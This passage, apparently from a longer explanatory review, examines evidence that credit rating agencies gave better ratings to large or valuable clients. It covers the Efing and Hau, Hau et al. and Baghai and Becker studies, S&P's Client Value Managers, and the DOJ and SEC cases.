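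Banks had a further reason to turn mortgages into highly rated securities, because they needed less capital to hold the securities than the loans. In July 2004, US regulators exempted banks from an accounting rule that would have brought most securitized assets back onto their books. Banks could then hold no capital against securities they placed in separate vehicles, which borrowed short-term to pay for them. The banks still bore the risk, since they usually guaranteed the vehicles' funding. The market for this short-term borrowing grew from about $600 billion to $1.2 trillion by the summer of 2007.

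If the large issuers were mostly banks eager to save capital, that motive, rather than their importance to the agencies, might explain their higher yields. He and colleagues therefore allow for a separate effect on securities that banks and savings institutions issued after July 2004. Spreads on the AAA tranches of these securities were 10% to 15% higher, which suggests that capital rules did matter. The effect of issuer size stayed about the same, so capital rules do not explain it.

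The banks' securities, however, give a reason for caution about yields. Their AAA tranches from after July 2004 yielded more at issue, but by 2009 their prices had fallen no further than others and, if anything, slightly less. Buyers may have misjudged those tranches, or the extra yield may have compensated them for something other than credit risk. The same could be true of some of the extra yield on large issuers' AAA tranches.

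### S&P's ratings when there was nothing to sell

A different challenge is evidence that an agency could be badly wrong even with almost no new business to win. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, examined how S&P rated existing subprime securities after the market for new ones closed. Issuers sold $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. If the hope of new fees alone had kept ratings high, S&P should have cut them quickly.

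S&P cut many ratings, but too few and not by enough, according to Lucas. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a group of market indices would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July the UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, 39 of which S&P rated investment grade. Lucas worked at UBS at the time and cites its research, so he is not a detached judge, but all 257 bonds did later lose their entire principal.

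Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge the securities. Lucas doubts that S&P feared losing other business from the banks that had arranged the subprime deals, because a bank that boycotted S&P would have found it harder to get its own clients the best available rating. Companies outside structured finance didn't care how S&P graded subprime bonds, and many of their investors insisted on an S&P rating. The banks had also largely given up on subprime. UBS had recognised $37.4 billion in losses by April 2008, and its analysts were publishing much gloomier forecasts than S&P's.

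This is good evidence that ratings can be too high even when an agency has no fee to gain, and that removing the fee would not by itself make an agency competent. It is weaker evidence that S&P had no other motive. A steep downgrade would have meant admitting that the original rating was wrong. The agencies also say that investors want stable ratings, and they revise them gradually on purpose. Fitch, which faced the same empty market, cut its subprime ratings further than S&P, though Lucas thinks its cuts were still too small.

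Lucas does not clear the issuer-pays model either. He says S&P lost its skill because it could earn money for decades without being good at credit analysis. His evidence is about how agencies monitored old securities, and it does not compare large issuers with small ones. An agency could have lacked skill and also favored its best clients when it first rated their deals.

### Honest errors that happen to favour large issuers

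The agencies say in their defence that they, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, quote Moody's testimony that it raised its loss forecasts and the protection it required against losses by about 30% from 2003 to 2006. They studied 3,144 deals backed by subprime or somewhat safer Alt-A loans. After adjusting for the risk of the loans, they found that this protection increased until 2004 but decreased from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. Ratings carried useful information throughout. Standards declined when business was at its peak, which is consistent with an explanation based on incentives, but Ashcraft and colleagues do not regard their results as conclusive on that point.

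He and colleagues' main reply to the model-error explanation is that the rating mistakes varied with the size of the issuer and the state of the market. A model error that affected every deal equally would make all the ratings too high, but it would not explain why large issuers' securities paid higher yields and then lost more.

But a model can also be wrong about some loans more than others. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with many loans to borrowers without fully documented income did worse than their ratings implied, even in deals from before the crisis years. If large issuers sold more such loans during the boom, an honest agency with a poor model would have overrated their securities. Buyers who noticed the missing documents would have demanded more yield, and the securities would have fallen further in the crash. He, Qian and Strahan had no measure of documentation, so they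 cannot rule this out. Issuer fixed effects would not remove the problem if an issuer relied more on such loans as it grew.

A large issuer could even have deliberately looked for and found the model's weak points. Ashcraft and colleagues mention a 2010 press report that New York's attorney general was investigating eight large issuers for allegedly manipulating ratings. The alleged methods included reverse-engineering the agencies' models, sometimes with the help of former agency employees, and misreporting information about the loans. An issuer with many deals has more chances to learn how a model works and more to gain from doing so. Exploiting the model would make its ratings too generous even if the agency did not favour it.

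An issuer's market share does not show whether it is good at exploiting a rating model or an agency is anxious to keep it as a client. Efing and Hau later came closer to separating the two by using the amount of business each issuer and agency did together.

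## Efing and Hau on the business shared by an issuer and an agency

Efing and Hau compared agencies that worked for the same issuer, whereas He, Qian and Strahan compared large issuers with small ones. From 1999 to 2011, Bank of America gave S&P $157 billion of business and Fitch $89 billion, a difference of 76%. Deutsche Bank gave S&P more than twice as much as Moody's, while the Dutch bank Rabobank gave Moody's more than three times as much as S&P. If agencies favour good clients, S&P should be more generous to Deutsche Bank than Moody's is, and the reverse should be true for Rabobank.

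An issuer's skill, reputation and finances are the same whichever agency rates its deals, so they cannot explain why one agency treats it better than another. Issuer fixed effects remove these traits but keep the differences in how much business the issuer does with each agency. In the market-share study, by contrast, they removed most of the variation in issuer size.

Efing and Hau also relied less on buyers' judgement, because they compared the ratings with data on the loans and on each deal's protection against losses.

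### Turning a deal's grades into one score

An agency grades each tranche separately, but the data on loan quality cover the whole pool, so Efing and Hau needed one number for an agency's view of an entire deal. Because the step from BBB to junk matters far more than the step from AAA to AA, they gave each grade a value in basis points, equal to the extra yield that buyers demanded on average compared with AAA. They adjusted for factors including the tranche's size and expected life, the sale date and market interest rates. AAA counts as 0, AA as about 1, A as 26, BBB as 78 and anything below investment grade as 261.

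Deal score = sum over all tranches of (share of the deal × value of the grade)

A lower score means better ratings. The $100 million deal described earlier had 80% in a AAA tranche, 10% in a BBB tranche and 10% in a B tranche, so its score is:

(0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 78) + (0.1 × 261) = 33.9 basis points

If the agency lets the issuer move $5 million from BBB to AAA, the score falls to 30. The score also reflects favours that don't change the size of the AAA slice. For example, if the agency graded the middle tranche A instead of BBB, the score would fall to about 29.

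Each grade has the same value whoever sells the security, so buyers' distrust of a particular bank does not affect that bank's score. The exact values do not seem to matter much, since Efing and Hau got very similar results when they replaced the yields with the capital that US life insurers must hold against each grade, which ranges from 0.4% to 30%.

Efing and Hau measured shared business by adding up the face value of all the securities that the issuer sold and the agency rated from six months before a deal to six months after it. The median total was $3.6 billion and the average was $10.2 billion. The measure covers only securities built from pools of loans or other debts, so it leaves out any other fees the issuer paid the agency.

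### A mostly European sample

Efing and Hau started with 7,255 deals from Europe and North America, but had complete data on the loans and protections for only 672. Of these, 620 were European and 52 North American. Most deals had ratings from more than one agency, so the sample contained 1,404 deal-agency pairs for 1999 to 2011. Moody's supplied 620 of the ratings, S&P 433 and Fitch 351. The loan data came from a Moody's database, which probably helps explain why Moody's had rated so many of the deals.

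Their main measure of loan quality was the share of loans at least 90 days overdue nine months after the deal closed. They also controlled for bond insurance, cash reserves, any surplus of loans over securities, the number of tranches, the type of loan, its country and the date. These controls are better than those in the market-share study, which had no data on how the loans performed. But nine months is short for a mortgage, and borrowers who paid on time in their first year could still default in a recession.

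They also tested a larger sample that included deals lacking some of this information, with 8,544 pairs from 4,337 deals. The link between business and better ratings was only slightly weaker. About 80% of these observations lacked at least one control, so the result is more general but does less to rule out differences in risk as the explanation.

### How much better the ratings were

The main regression relates the logarithm of the deal score to the logarithm of shared business. With issuer fixed effects, the coefficient is −0.285 (standard error 0.083), so doubling the shared business is associated with a score about 18% lower. Without them, the coefficient is −0.195. Adding issuer fixed effects therefore increases the estimated favour, whereas it eliminated the AAA advantage that He and colleagues found.

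Efing and Hau report that one standard deviation more business improves the score by 41%, or about 4 basis points on an average of 10. They multiply the standard deviation of log business, 1.44, by 0.285 to get 0.41. However, 0.41 is a change in a logarithm, and for a change this large it is not close to the percentage change. The conversion is:

1 − e^(−0.41) = 1 − 0.66 = 0.34

The improvement is therefore roughly 34%, or 3.4 basis points on the average score. For a deal of average size, $2.08 billion, that would be worth about $700,000 a year to the issuer if buyers paid the usual price for each grade. The average score is well above the median, though, and a deal with the median score of 4 would improve by only about 1.4 basis points.

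Because the measure of business is logarithmic, one standard deviation also means 4.2 times as much business. Of the 12 leading clients whose totals Efing and Hau list, only Rabobank had a gap that wide between two of its agencies. For Bank of America, which gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, the coefficient implies a score about 15% better from S&P, or 1.5 basis points on an average deal. The 15% figure is a better guide than 34% to how differently two agencies would treat a typical large issuer.

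The regression controls for the issuer but not for the individual deal, so the result reflects differences between agencies and also any tendency for an issuer to receive better ratings in its busier years. Controlling for each deal would be stricter, because two agencies that rate the same deal are assessing the same loans.

### Complex deals, boom years and the three agencies

Efing and Hau also tested whether favours were larger during the boom and in complicated deals, where agencies should find them easier to hide. They measured complexity by the number of tranches. The table converts their estimates into the improvement in the score for a one-standard-deviation increase in business.

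| Deals or agency | Coefficient | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | −0.285 | 34% |
| Two tranches | −0.072 | 10% |
| Four tranches | −0.214 | 27% |
| Eight tranches | −0.498 | 51% |
| Issued 2004–2006 | −0.468 | 49% |
| Issued 2007–2008 | −0.247 | 30% |
| Issued in other years | −0.173 | 22% |
| Moody's | −0.245 | 30% |
| S&P | −0.319 | 37% |
| Fitch | −0.328 | 38% |

The link between business and ratings was more than twice as strong from 2004 to 2006 as in the calmer years. In 2007 and 2008 it fell back to a level not statistically distinguishable from that of the calmer years. This fits the argument that a rating agency gives in more readily when defaults are rare. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, from 2013, Efing and Hau also report that the effect was strongest before the crisis and for deals with the worst loans.

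The result for complex deals is harder to interpret. An agency cannot favour a deal with a single AAA tranche, which already has the best possible score, but it can adjust many grades in a deal with eight tranches. Agencies also have more room to disagree honestly about complex deals, and an issuer can exploit that by choosing the agency with the more favourable opinion.

All three agencies gave better ratings to clients that brought them more business, and the link was stronger at S&P and Fitch than at Moody's. Efing and Hau also conclude that, apart from this favouritism, S&P and Fitch were stricter than Moody's, but that estimate is for a hypothetical client that brings an agency almost no business. By their figures, S&P became more lenient than Moody's once a client's business with it reached about $1.1 billion a year, and Fitch once it reached about $2.9 billion. The average differences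 between the agencies were small and not significant.

The effect was larger for mortgage securities (−0.341) than for securities backed by other assets (−0.185), but this difference was not significant either.

### Thinner cushions over worse loans

Efing and Hau also made a simpler check without a regression. They compared the deals of each agency's top 5% of clients, ranked by shared business from 1999 to 2011, with the average for all deals. The subordination figures are for the AAA tranches.

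| | Subordination, all deals | Subordination, top 5% of clients | Overdue loans, all deals | Overdue loans, top 5% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33.1% | 24.5% | 1.24% | 1.55% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 26.9% | 1.60% | 2.19% |
| Fitch | 24.2% | 16.8% | 1.58% | 2.03% |

The top clients' deals had less subordination even though more of their loans were overdue, and they also had less bond insurance. The gap in subordination between top clients and other issuers is wider than the table shows, because the average for all deals includes the top clients, who sold nearly half of the deals that Moody's and S&P rated. Without them, the average works out at about 40% for Moody's, 43% for S&P and 28% for Fitch.

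This is striking, but the comparison mixes very different securities. A deal with no AAA tranche counts as having 100% subordination, so a small issuer that sold a few such deals would raise the average for minor clients. The figures for overdue loans come from far fewer deals than those for subordination (622 against 3,199 at Moody's), and the difference between top and other clients is only weakly significant for Moody's and Fitch.

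Efing and Hau therefore repeated their main regression with subordination in place of the deal score. One standard deviation more business was associated with a cushion about 25% thinner, or 28% by their own approximation. A cushion of 8%, the median in the smaller sample, would shrink to about 6%. With the controls in place, the favourable treatment remains but is much smaller than the gap in the table.

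### Did the business or the good ratings come first?

If issuers sent more work to agencies that already rated them generously, the same link between business and favorable ratings would appear, even if the agencies never considered the fees.

Agency fixed effects rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that one agency is lenient with everyone and so attracts business from all issuers. When Efing and Hau added them, the main coefficient hardly changed (−0.289). But an agency could be lenient only with certain issuers, for honest reasons. Suppose Moody's model predicted fewer defaults on Dutch mortgages than S&P's did. Rabobank would get better ratings from Moody's and would sensibly send it more deals. Controls for country and loan type would not remove this effect, because they adjust for how risky Dutch mortgages are in general, not for a disagreement between two agencies about that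 risk.

Efing and Hau measured shared business over the six months on either side of a deal. Their results held when they instead used the 12 months on either side, only the six months after the deal, or only the 12 months after it.

These windows do not show whether the generous grades or the business came first. Good grades will go with more business afterwards if an agency rates generously to win future deals, but also if an issuer rewards an agency for generous grades. A window covering only earlier business would show that the grade in question did not bring in the work, although the agency might have been lenient with that issuer for years. A change in business for reasons unrelated to ratings, such as a merger between two issuers, would be a cleaner test.

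The finding would still be a concern if causation ran the other way and issuers rewarded lenient agencies with more business, because agencies would then have a reason to be lenient. The raters in the Göttingen experiment seem to have understood this incentive. But reverse causation would weaken the claim that agencies lower their standards for clients who are already important.

Top clients' better ratings may also have been accurate. An agency that has rated 20 of a bank's deals may know that the bank checks its borrowers carefully, while an agency that has rated two may not. Efing and Hau measure only whether some clients got better ratings than others, and acknowledge that minor clients' ratings need not have been accurate. The higher share of overdue loans in top clients' deals is evidence against this explanation, but losses over the life of the securities would be a much better test.

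### S&P's Client Value Managers

A client's importance can affect its ratings only if commercial concerns reach the people who set those ratings. The S&P memorandum of 1 July 2004, mentioned earlier, provided a way for this to happen. In it, the executives Joanne Rose and Tom Gillis set out how the company would decide on criteria for rating structured securities. It brought Client Value Managers into those discussions. These managers had "responsibility for managing the commercial relationship with clients", and colleagues were to consult them "for client information and feedback", according to passages of the Justice Department's complaint that Efing and Hau quote.

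Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings, had objected to the new process, asking what a "rating implication" had to do with "the search for truth". According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Treble Damages, Civil Penalties and Permanent Injunction*, from a parallel 2013 lawsuit, he later testified that he could not see why Client Value Managers should help develop criteria. S&P answered that recent regulations required it to discuss proposed criteria with the market, as CBS News' *S&P lawsuit* reported. That is a reasonable defence of inviting comments from bankers and investors, but a weaker one for consulting its own client managers.

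In September 2004, two months after the memorandum, S&P promised in a published code that business relationships would not affect its ratings. Its staff were then updating the model they used to rate collateralized debt obligations. In July 2005 a Client Value Manager passed on an investment bank's complaint that the new version would take away S&P's advantage over Moody's and Fitch on certain lower-rated pools. The manager in charge of these ratings soon reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release, and cited the bank's warning about lost business. S&P acknowledged these facts in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*.

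The California Attorney General described similar pressure over mortgage securities. In May 2006 a banker who had heard S&P was tightening its method warned a Client Value Manager that the bank might use only Moody's and Fitch for some deals. The head of the client managers for mortgage securities assured executives that S&P had not meant to lose a significant number of deals, and said it had been more liberal than Moody's for over a year. The complaint also describes an updated mortgage model, which S&P's tests in 2004 had shown would lower many ratings. An analyst wrote in March 2005 that S&P could have released the model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the results to protect market share. A Client Value Manager replied that he had influenced the delay.

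These documents show that S&P took clients' complaints into account when making decisions about rating models, and that it delayed at least one model partly because of them. They are weaker evidence for the pattern that Efing and Hau found, because a looser model helps small issuers too, even if a bank that sells many securities gains most. The documents also concern only S&P, while the statistical link appears at Moody's and Fitch too.

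### How the Justice Department's case ended

The Department of Justice sued S&P in February 2013, alleging that the agency had lied about its independence and issued inflated ratings. The government sought about $5 billion under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting banks. Standard & Poor's (2013) called the case unjustified and without legal merit. JURIST's *Federal judge denies credit rating agency's motion to dismiss fraud lawsuit* (2013) reported that the judge refused to dismiss the suit that July. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

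The complaint relied on messages and internal documents. S&P described the employees' protests as internal squabbles and healthy debate. Efing and Hau pointed out in *Corrupted credit ratings* that the complaint contained no statistical evidence, and argued that their own results showed that favours were systematic across the industry. Regressions complement the messages by showing how often ratings were too generous, which a few alarming emails cannot do, but they cannot show why.

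The case ended in February 2015 without a trial or a court ruling on whether S&P had committed fraud. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The parties agreed to a dismissal that prevents the government from bringing the same claims again, and S&P withdrew its allegation that the government had sued in revenge for S&P's 2011 downgrade of US debt.

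The Department of Justice said in *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* that S&P had admitted that business concerns affected its decisions about rating models. The department's agreed statement of facts supports this. According to the statement, the head of the group that rated collateralized debt obligations had wanted an update to do little harm to S&P's business in lower-grade deals and to win it more business in higher-grade ones. The statement does not mention the July 2004 memorandum or say that any particular client received a better rating than it deserved.

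The statement also bears on Lucas's argument that S&P left ratings too high because its analysts lacked skill. In February 2007, when issuers were still selling subprime securities, S&P's monitoring staff recommended a public warning on parts of about 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals approved warnings on only 11. According to several colleagues, the head of the monitoring group regularly complained that executives were blocking downgrades for fear of losing business. At that time, at least, some of S&P's analysts saw the problem and thought commercial motives were keeping them from acting on it.

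### A threat to leave in 2017

In a later case, an individual issuer also used its business with S&P as leverage. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes a 2017 deal backed by mortgages too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. S&P first told the issuer that the deal's minimum protection, 0.65% of its value, was enough for a AAA rating. S&P's analysts then found a mistake and concluded that the minimum should be 0.75%. The issuer threatened to drop S&P from the deal and permanently stop doing business with it.

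Over the next five days, S&P's commercial staff repeatedly emailed and called the analysts. Compliance officers screened the messages, but two emails still reached the analysts with the commercial remarks that an officer had removed. The issuer urged the analysts to give credit for another feature of the deal. After working late into the night, the analysts decided that this feature made up the missing 0.10%. A committee approved the AAA rating. S&P's internal reviewers disagreed with the analysts' reasoning but found no breach of the rating criteria.

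S&P itself reported the episode to the SEC and paid a $2.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The rules bar an agency from issuing a rating if someone influenced by sales considerations takes part in it, whether or not the grade changes. The order therefore does not establish that the AAA was wrong or that the pressure produced it. S&P had not rated anything for this issuer since early 2015, so the threat concerned business that S&P hoped to win, which would not have shown up in a measure of past fees.

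## Banks and Indian companies that paid for one service and were rated on another

An issuer often buys more than one service from a rating agency. A bank that borrows by selling bonds needs a rating of its own, and it may also pay the same agency to rate the mortgage securities it sells. An industrial company may hire its agency as a consultant. If such a client left, the agency could lose far more than the fee for the client's own rating.

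### Ranking banks by rating and by risk

Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013), in *Bank ratings*, examined 38,753 quarterly ratings that S&P, Moody's and Fitch gave to 369 US and European banks from 1990 to 2011. They measured risk by expected default frequencies rather than actual defaults, because few banks default and governments rescue many that otherwise would. These frequencies are estimates of a bank's chance of defaulting within a year, which a division of Moody's calculates from the bank's debts and share price. The estimate rises when the value of the bank's assets swings more widely or falls closer to what the bank owes. By using Moody's own figures, Hau and colleagues avoided the charge that they had picked a model to make the agencies look bad.

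Each quarter they ranked all the ratings from best to worst, and broke ties with the agencies' announcements about which ratings might soon change. They then ranked the banks by expected default frequency two years later and compared the two positions:

Rating error = (rank by default risk − rank by rating) ÷ (number of ratings − 1)

Suppose there are 101 ratings, and a bank comes 20th by rating but 35th by risk. The agency ranked it 15 places too high, so the rating's error is 15 ÷ 100, or 0.15. A negative error means the agency was too harsh.

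Because the method compares ranks, a crisis that makes every bank riskier does not count as a mistake by the agencies. But the errors also average zero by construction, so the method would have found nothing if the agencies had overrated all banks equally.

The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.2, and among banks rated A− or better there was practically none outside the crisis. Hau and colleagues conclude that good bank ratings gave investors little information about risk. Ricardo Correa, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, was less sure that the ratings were at fault. Correa (2012), in *Discussion of "Bank ratings"*, pointed out that agencies try to look past the ups and downs of the business cycle, while an expected default frequency measures risk at one moment and moves with share prices. Ratings matched risk estimates from bond prices and default insurance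 much better. Some of the apparent error in the ratings therefore probably comes from the expected default frequencies. That would create false signs of favouritism only if the error in those frequencies depended on a bank's size or its business with the agency.

### Large banks and good customers

Larger banks got better ratings than their default risk justified. A difference of two standard deviations in size went with an error in the larger bank's favor of 15 places in a ranking of 100. That is roughly the step from A− to A, which saved banks about 40 basis points on their bonds. Hau and colleagues measure size in logarithms, so two standard deviations means a bank 36 times as large. Doubling a bank's assets went with an error of about three places.

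In January 2007, just before the crisis, the most overrated fifth of banks had average assets of $713 billion, compared with $74 billion for the most underrated fifth. The largest banks were also overrepresented among those whose ratings fell furthest over the next two years.

Hau and colleagues measured each bank's other business with an agency by adding up the securities backed by mortgages and other loans that the bank sold and the agency rated from 1990 to 2012. Efing and Hau measured shared business in a similar way, but counted only the months around a deal. Only 53 of the 369 banks were among the 200 largest issuers of such securities, and Hau and colleagues treated the others as having sold none.

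Banks with two standard deviations more of this business had an error of about 10 places per 100 in their favour, in addition to the effect of size. Since most banks had no such business, this mainly compares banks that had some with banks that had none. The table applies these estimates to more familiar changes.

| Change in the client | Change in rating error, places per 100 |
|---|---|
| Bank's assets double | 3 |
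| Bank's assets grow 36-fold | 15 |
| Business with the agency rises from nothing to $1 billion | 10 |
| Business with the agency rises from $1 billion to $10 billion | 1 |

The last two rows depend on the logarithmic formula, which assumes that the first billion matters far more than the next nine. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agencies favoured banks that were also securitization clients than that they favoured the largest clients most.

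Moody's and Fitch rejected the findings. In Treasury & Risk's *Large banks win higher credit ratings* (2012), a Moody's spokesman said the company strongly disagreed with the methodology but gave no details. Dan Noonan of Fitch called it "a cynical leap" to infer a conflict of interest because large banks might be stronger clients. Noonan had a point about size, because agencies have an innocent reason to rate large banks more highly.

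### When a government will pay the lenders

Governments are more likely to rescue a large bank than a small one, so lending to a large bank can be safer even if the bank itself is no sounder. Suppose two banks each have a 2% chance of failing. If they failed, the government would certainly not rescue the small bank's lenders, but there is a 75% chance it would rescue the large bank's. The large bank's lenders therefore face only a 0.5% chance of loss, so an agency would be right to give that bank a better rating.

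The expected default frequency might miss this difference because it relies on share prices, and shareholders can lose everything in a rescue that repays the lenders in full. The two banks could then have the same expected default frequency, and Hau and colleagues' method would count the large bank's deserved advantage as an error.

Hau and colleagues tested this explanation using the stand-alone ratings that Moody's and Fitch also publish, which assess a bank's strength without outside help. The gap between a bank's stand-alone and ordinary rankings measures how much the agency raises the bank's ranking for government support. Controlling for this gap reduced the estimated effect of size only from 0.048 to 0.044, about a twelfth. They conclude that government support explains little of the advantage.

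That conclusion is too confident. If the control captured support accurately and share prices did not reflect it, each place that a bank gained from support should have added about one place to its apparent error, but the estimate was only a third of a place. Either share prices already reflected some of the support, or the control measured it badly. There is reason to suspect bad measurement, at least at Fitch. According to beSpacific's *Working Paper*, a notice of research from the Bank for International Settlements, Fitch's stand-alone scale had only nine points until July 2011, when Fitch expanded it to 21. A coarse scale hides some differences between banks, so a control based on it removes too little of the effect of support.

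Correa recommended ranking banks by their stand-alone ratings instead, which would have been a cleaner test. He also showed that the correlation between a bank's size and the government support in its Moody's rating rose from 0.15 in 2003–2004 to 0.31 in 2009–2010, after the crisis.

Agencies may also have honestly misjudged how fragile large banks were. When Hau and colleagues compared each rating with default risk at the same date instead of two years later, the effect of size fell by half, to about eight places per 100 for a bank 36 times as large. They say slow learning about large banks could therefore explain up to half of the size effect. The effect of securitization business hardly changed.

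### One bank, two agencies

The securitization result is better evidence of favouritism than the size result because one client may have given different agencies very different amounts of business, as in Efing and Hau's study. A government's willingness to rescue a bank does not depend on which agency rates the bank. The expected default frequency at a given date is also the same for every agency, so flaws in it largely cancel out when two agencies' ratings of the same bank are compared.

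This comparison also bears on two objections to the securitization result. Correa suggested that banks that securitized heavily might have had a business model that made their share prices, and so their expected default frequencies, more volatile. Isabel Schnabel, an economist whose comments appeared with the published article, argued that agencies might have underestimated the risks of securitization. Banks that securitized heavily would then have had inflated ratings even if the fees had not influenced any agency. She complained that the study did not control for a bank's total securitization.

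Hau and colleagues partly answer both in a brief footnote, where they report that the effect remains when they add issuer fixed effects. Because they measured securitization over the whole period, these fixed effects remove each bank's total and leave only the differences between its agencies. But they do not report the size of the effect with this control. The figure of 10 places comes from a regression without it, so it may include some of what Correa and Schnabel described.

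As in Efing and Hau's study, an agency might honestly think better of a bank than other agencies do, and win more of the bank's deals as a result. Hau and colleagues dealt with one version of this problem by excluding guaranteed securities, whose ratings depend on the guarantor's strength. The result did not change, but only 3.7% of deals had guarantees.

A bigger problem is that the measure of business runs to 2012, so for a rating from 2001 it includes 11 years of later deals, some of which may have been a reward for the rating. In the discussion of the paper, Marques-Ibanez shared Schnabel's caution about blaming conflicts of interest and called the results on size particularly robust. The size results are statistically robust, but the comparison between agencies is better evidence that business with a client affects its ratings.

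### What Indian companies paid their raters

Hau and colleagues had to use the volume of securities to infer how much issuers paid the agencies, but agencies in India had to disclose some of this information. In May 2010 the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), told rating agencies to publish each year what share of their income from each issuer came from services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to test whether companies that bought such services got better ratings.

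The services included risk management, industry analysis, information technology and management consulting. They were a large business. At CRISIL, India's biggest agency, ratings brought in only 36% of revenue in the 2013 fiscal year. S&P's parent company owned most of CRISIL, and Moody's owned half of ICRA, a rival agency.

Baghai and Becker collected 26,760 observations from 2010 to 2015, each covering one company, one agency and one year. Of the 7,083 companies, 473 bought non-rating services at some point, accounting for 1,165 observations. The disclosures identified the companies that had paid, but the rule did not require exact amounts. CRISIL and, for two years, ICRA volunteered enough information for Baghai and Becker to calculate the amount in three-quarters of the cases in which a company had paid.

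Companies that paid had ratings about three notches better than others in the same industry, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as A− to A. Most of this gap exists because strong companies were much more likely to buy the services, not because of favours. Payments were involved in 31% of AAA observations and fewer than 1% of those below investment grade.

Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. The gap shrank to 0.3 notches, equivalent to three in ten paying companies getting one extra notch. The estimate stayed the same when they also allowed for some agencies being more generous than others in a given year. It fell slightly, to about 0.25 notches, when they excluded banks and other financial firms, which might have influenced agencies in other ways.

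### Did paying more buy more?

Companies that paid an agency more also got better ratings from it relative to its rivals. Baghai and Becker say that doubling the payment goes with a rating about 0.4 notches higher, but this overstates their result. The estimate of 0.404 applies to the logarithm of one plus the payment in millions of rupees. For the median payer, doubling means going from 0.52 million to 1.04 million rupees:

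0.404 × ln(2.04 ÷ 1.52) = 0.12

The gain is therefore about an eighth of a notch. The table uses the same formula to show the gain from different payments, compared with paying nothing.

| Yearly payment for non-rating services | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| 0.52 million rupees (the median) | 0.17 notches |
| 1.65 million rupees (the average) | 0.39 notches |
| 10.9 million rupees | 1 notch |
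| 43 million rupees (the largest) | 1.5 notches |

Baghai and Becker estimate that a full-notch difference in rating is associated with a payment of about 2.6 million rupees ($38,000), but their own formula gives about four times that amount. They stress that they have no evidence that anyone bought a rating, since the payments were for consulting work.

A slightly higher rating can matter a great deal to a company just below a threshold. Indian pension insurers could buy only corporate bonds rated AA− or better, and mutual funds only those rated BBB− or better. Among companies that an unpaid agency had rated within three notches below one of these thresholds, the paid agency was more generous by about 0.85 notches. When the company's agencies also disagreed, the gap was about one notch.

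Baghai and Becker acknowledge that these larger figures should be treated with caution. They chose the companies partly because an unpaid agency had given them a low rating. Some of those ratings will have been low by chance, and any other agency, paid or not, would then tend to look generous by comparison.

### Defaults within the same grade

Baghai and Becker found that companies that paid were more likely to default on any of their debt in the year after the rating than others with the same grade. If the paid agencies had been right and the others too harsh, companies that paid should have defaulted no more often.

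| Companies | Average one-year default rate | Extra among those that paid, same grade |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | 1.1 to 1.5 points |
| Investment grade | 1.3% | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| Below investment grade | 8.3% | 11 to 13 points |

The figure for companies below investment grade is large but rests on few cases. Only about 45 of those 6,597 observations involved a payment, so the extra 12 percentage points or so amount to five or six defaults. No company rated AAA or AA defaulted, so the test cannot show whether ratings in those two grades were too high. Companies in those grades made almost two-thirds of all the payments in the ratings sample.

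The difference is also too large for the rating gap alone to explain. Across the sample, a rating one notch worse goes with a default rate about one percentage point higher. Inflating ratings by 0.3 notches should therefore raise the default rate within a grade by about 0.3 points, and by less among investment-grade companies. The actual difference was several times that. Companies that bought services may have been riskier in ways that the unpaid agencies missed too, or the favours may have been much larger for the few companies that went on to default.

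Default rates within a grade also tended to rise with the amount paid, but this result disappears in the strictest test, which compares only companies that had the same grade from the same agency in the same year. The evidence that bigger payments went with better ratings is stronger than the evidence that they went with less accurate ones.

Two agencies can rate the same company differently, so comparing their ratings holds the company constant. The default test cannot do this because each company has only one outcome, default or no default. It has to compare companies that paid for consulting with companies that did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

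### Why a company hires one agency and not another

As with the banks, the good opinion may have come before the payment, because a company might buy consulting from the agency that already thought well of it. Comparing agencies within the same company and year does not remove this problem, because the company may still have chosen between them on that basis.

When Baghai and Becker included payments from both the current and previous years, the previous year's payment predicted the current rating, while the current year's had no clear effect in the strictest version of the analysis. This fits the idea that generous ratings followed payment. It would also fit a relationship in which an agency had honestly thought highly of a company for years and the company had bought its services throughout.

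The default rates count against the most innocent explanation, that the consulting work revealed hidden strengths, and against the idea that good advice had made the companies safer. Companies may still have used the work to learn how the agency's model operated and then presented themselves accordingly. Baghai and Becker say they cannot tell this apart from an agency selling favours. The distinction matters for the question of leverage, but they say it matters little to investors, who get a poor-quality rating either way.

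The result may not apply to most companies. Only those with ratings from several agencies contribute to the main estimate, and at most 562 of the 1,165 cases of payment involved such a company. The disclosures also leave out what issuers paid for the ratings themselves. Baghai and Becker mention an earlier study by Butler and Cornaggia, which found no significant link between the fee and the rating for US bonds whose prospectuses gave the rating fee, though the sample was small and the estimate imprecise.

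### Known payments and estimated ones

The Indian payment figures are better evidence of a client's value to an agency than the face value of the securities the client sold. Large issuers could negotiate discounts, so a bank that sold ten times as many securities as another did not necessarily pay ten times as much. Hau and colleagues also had to assume that a bank outside the top 200 issuers had no such business. In India, a company missing from an agency's list had bought nothing that the agency had to report. The Indian payments are also listed by year, so researchers can check whether a payment came before a rating.

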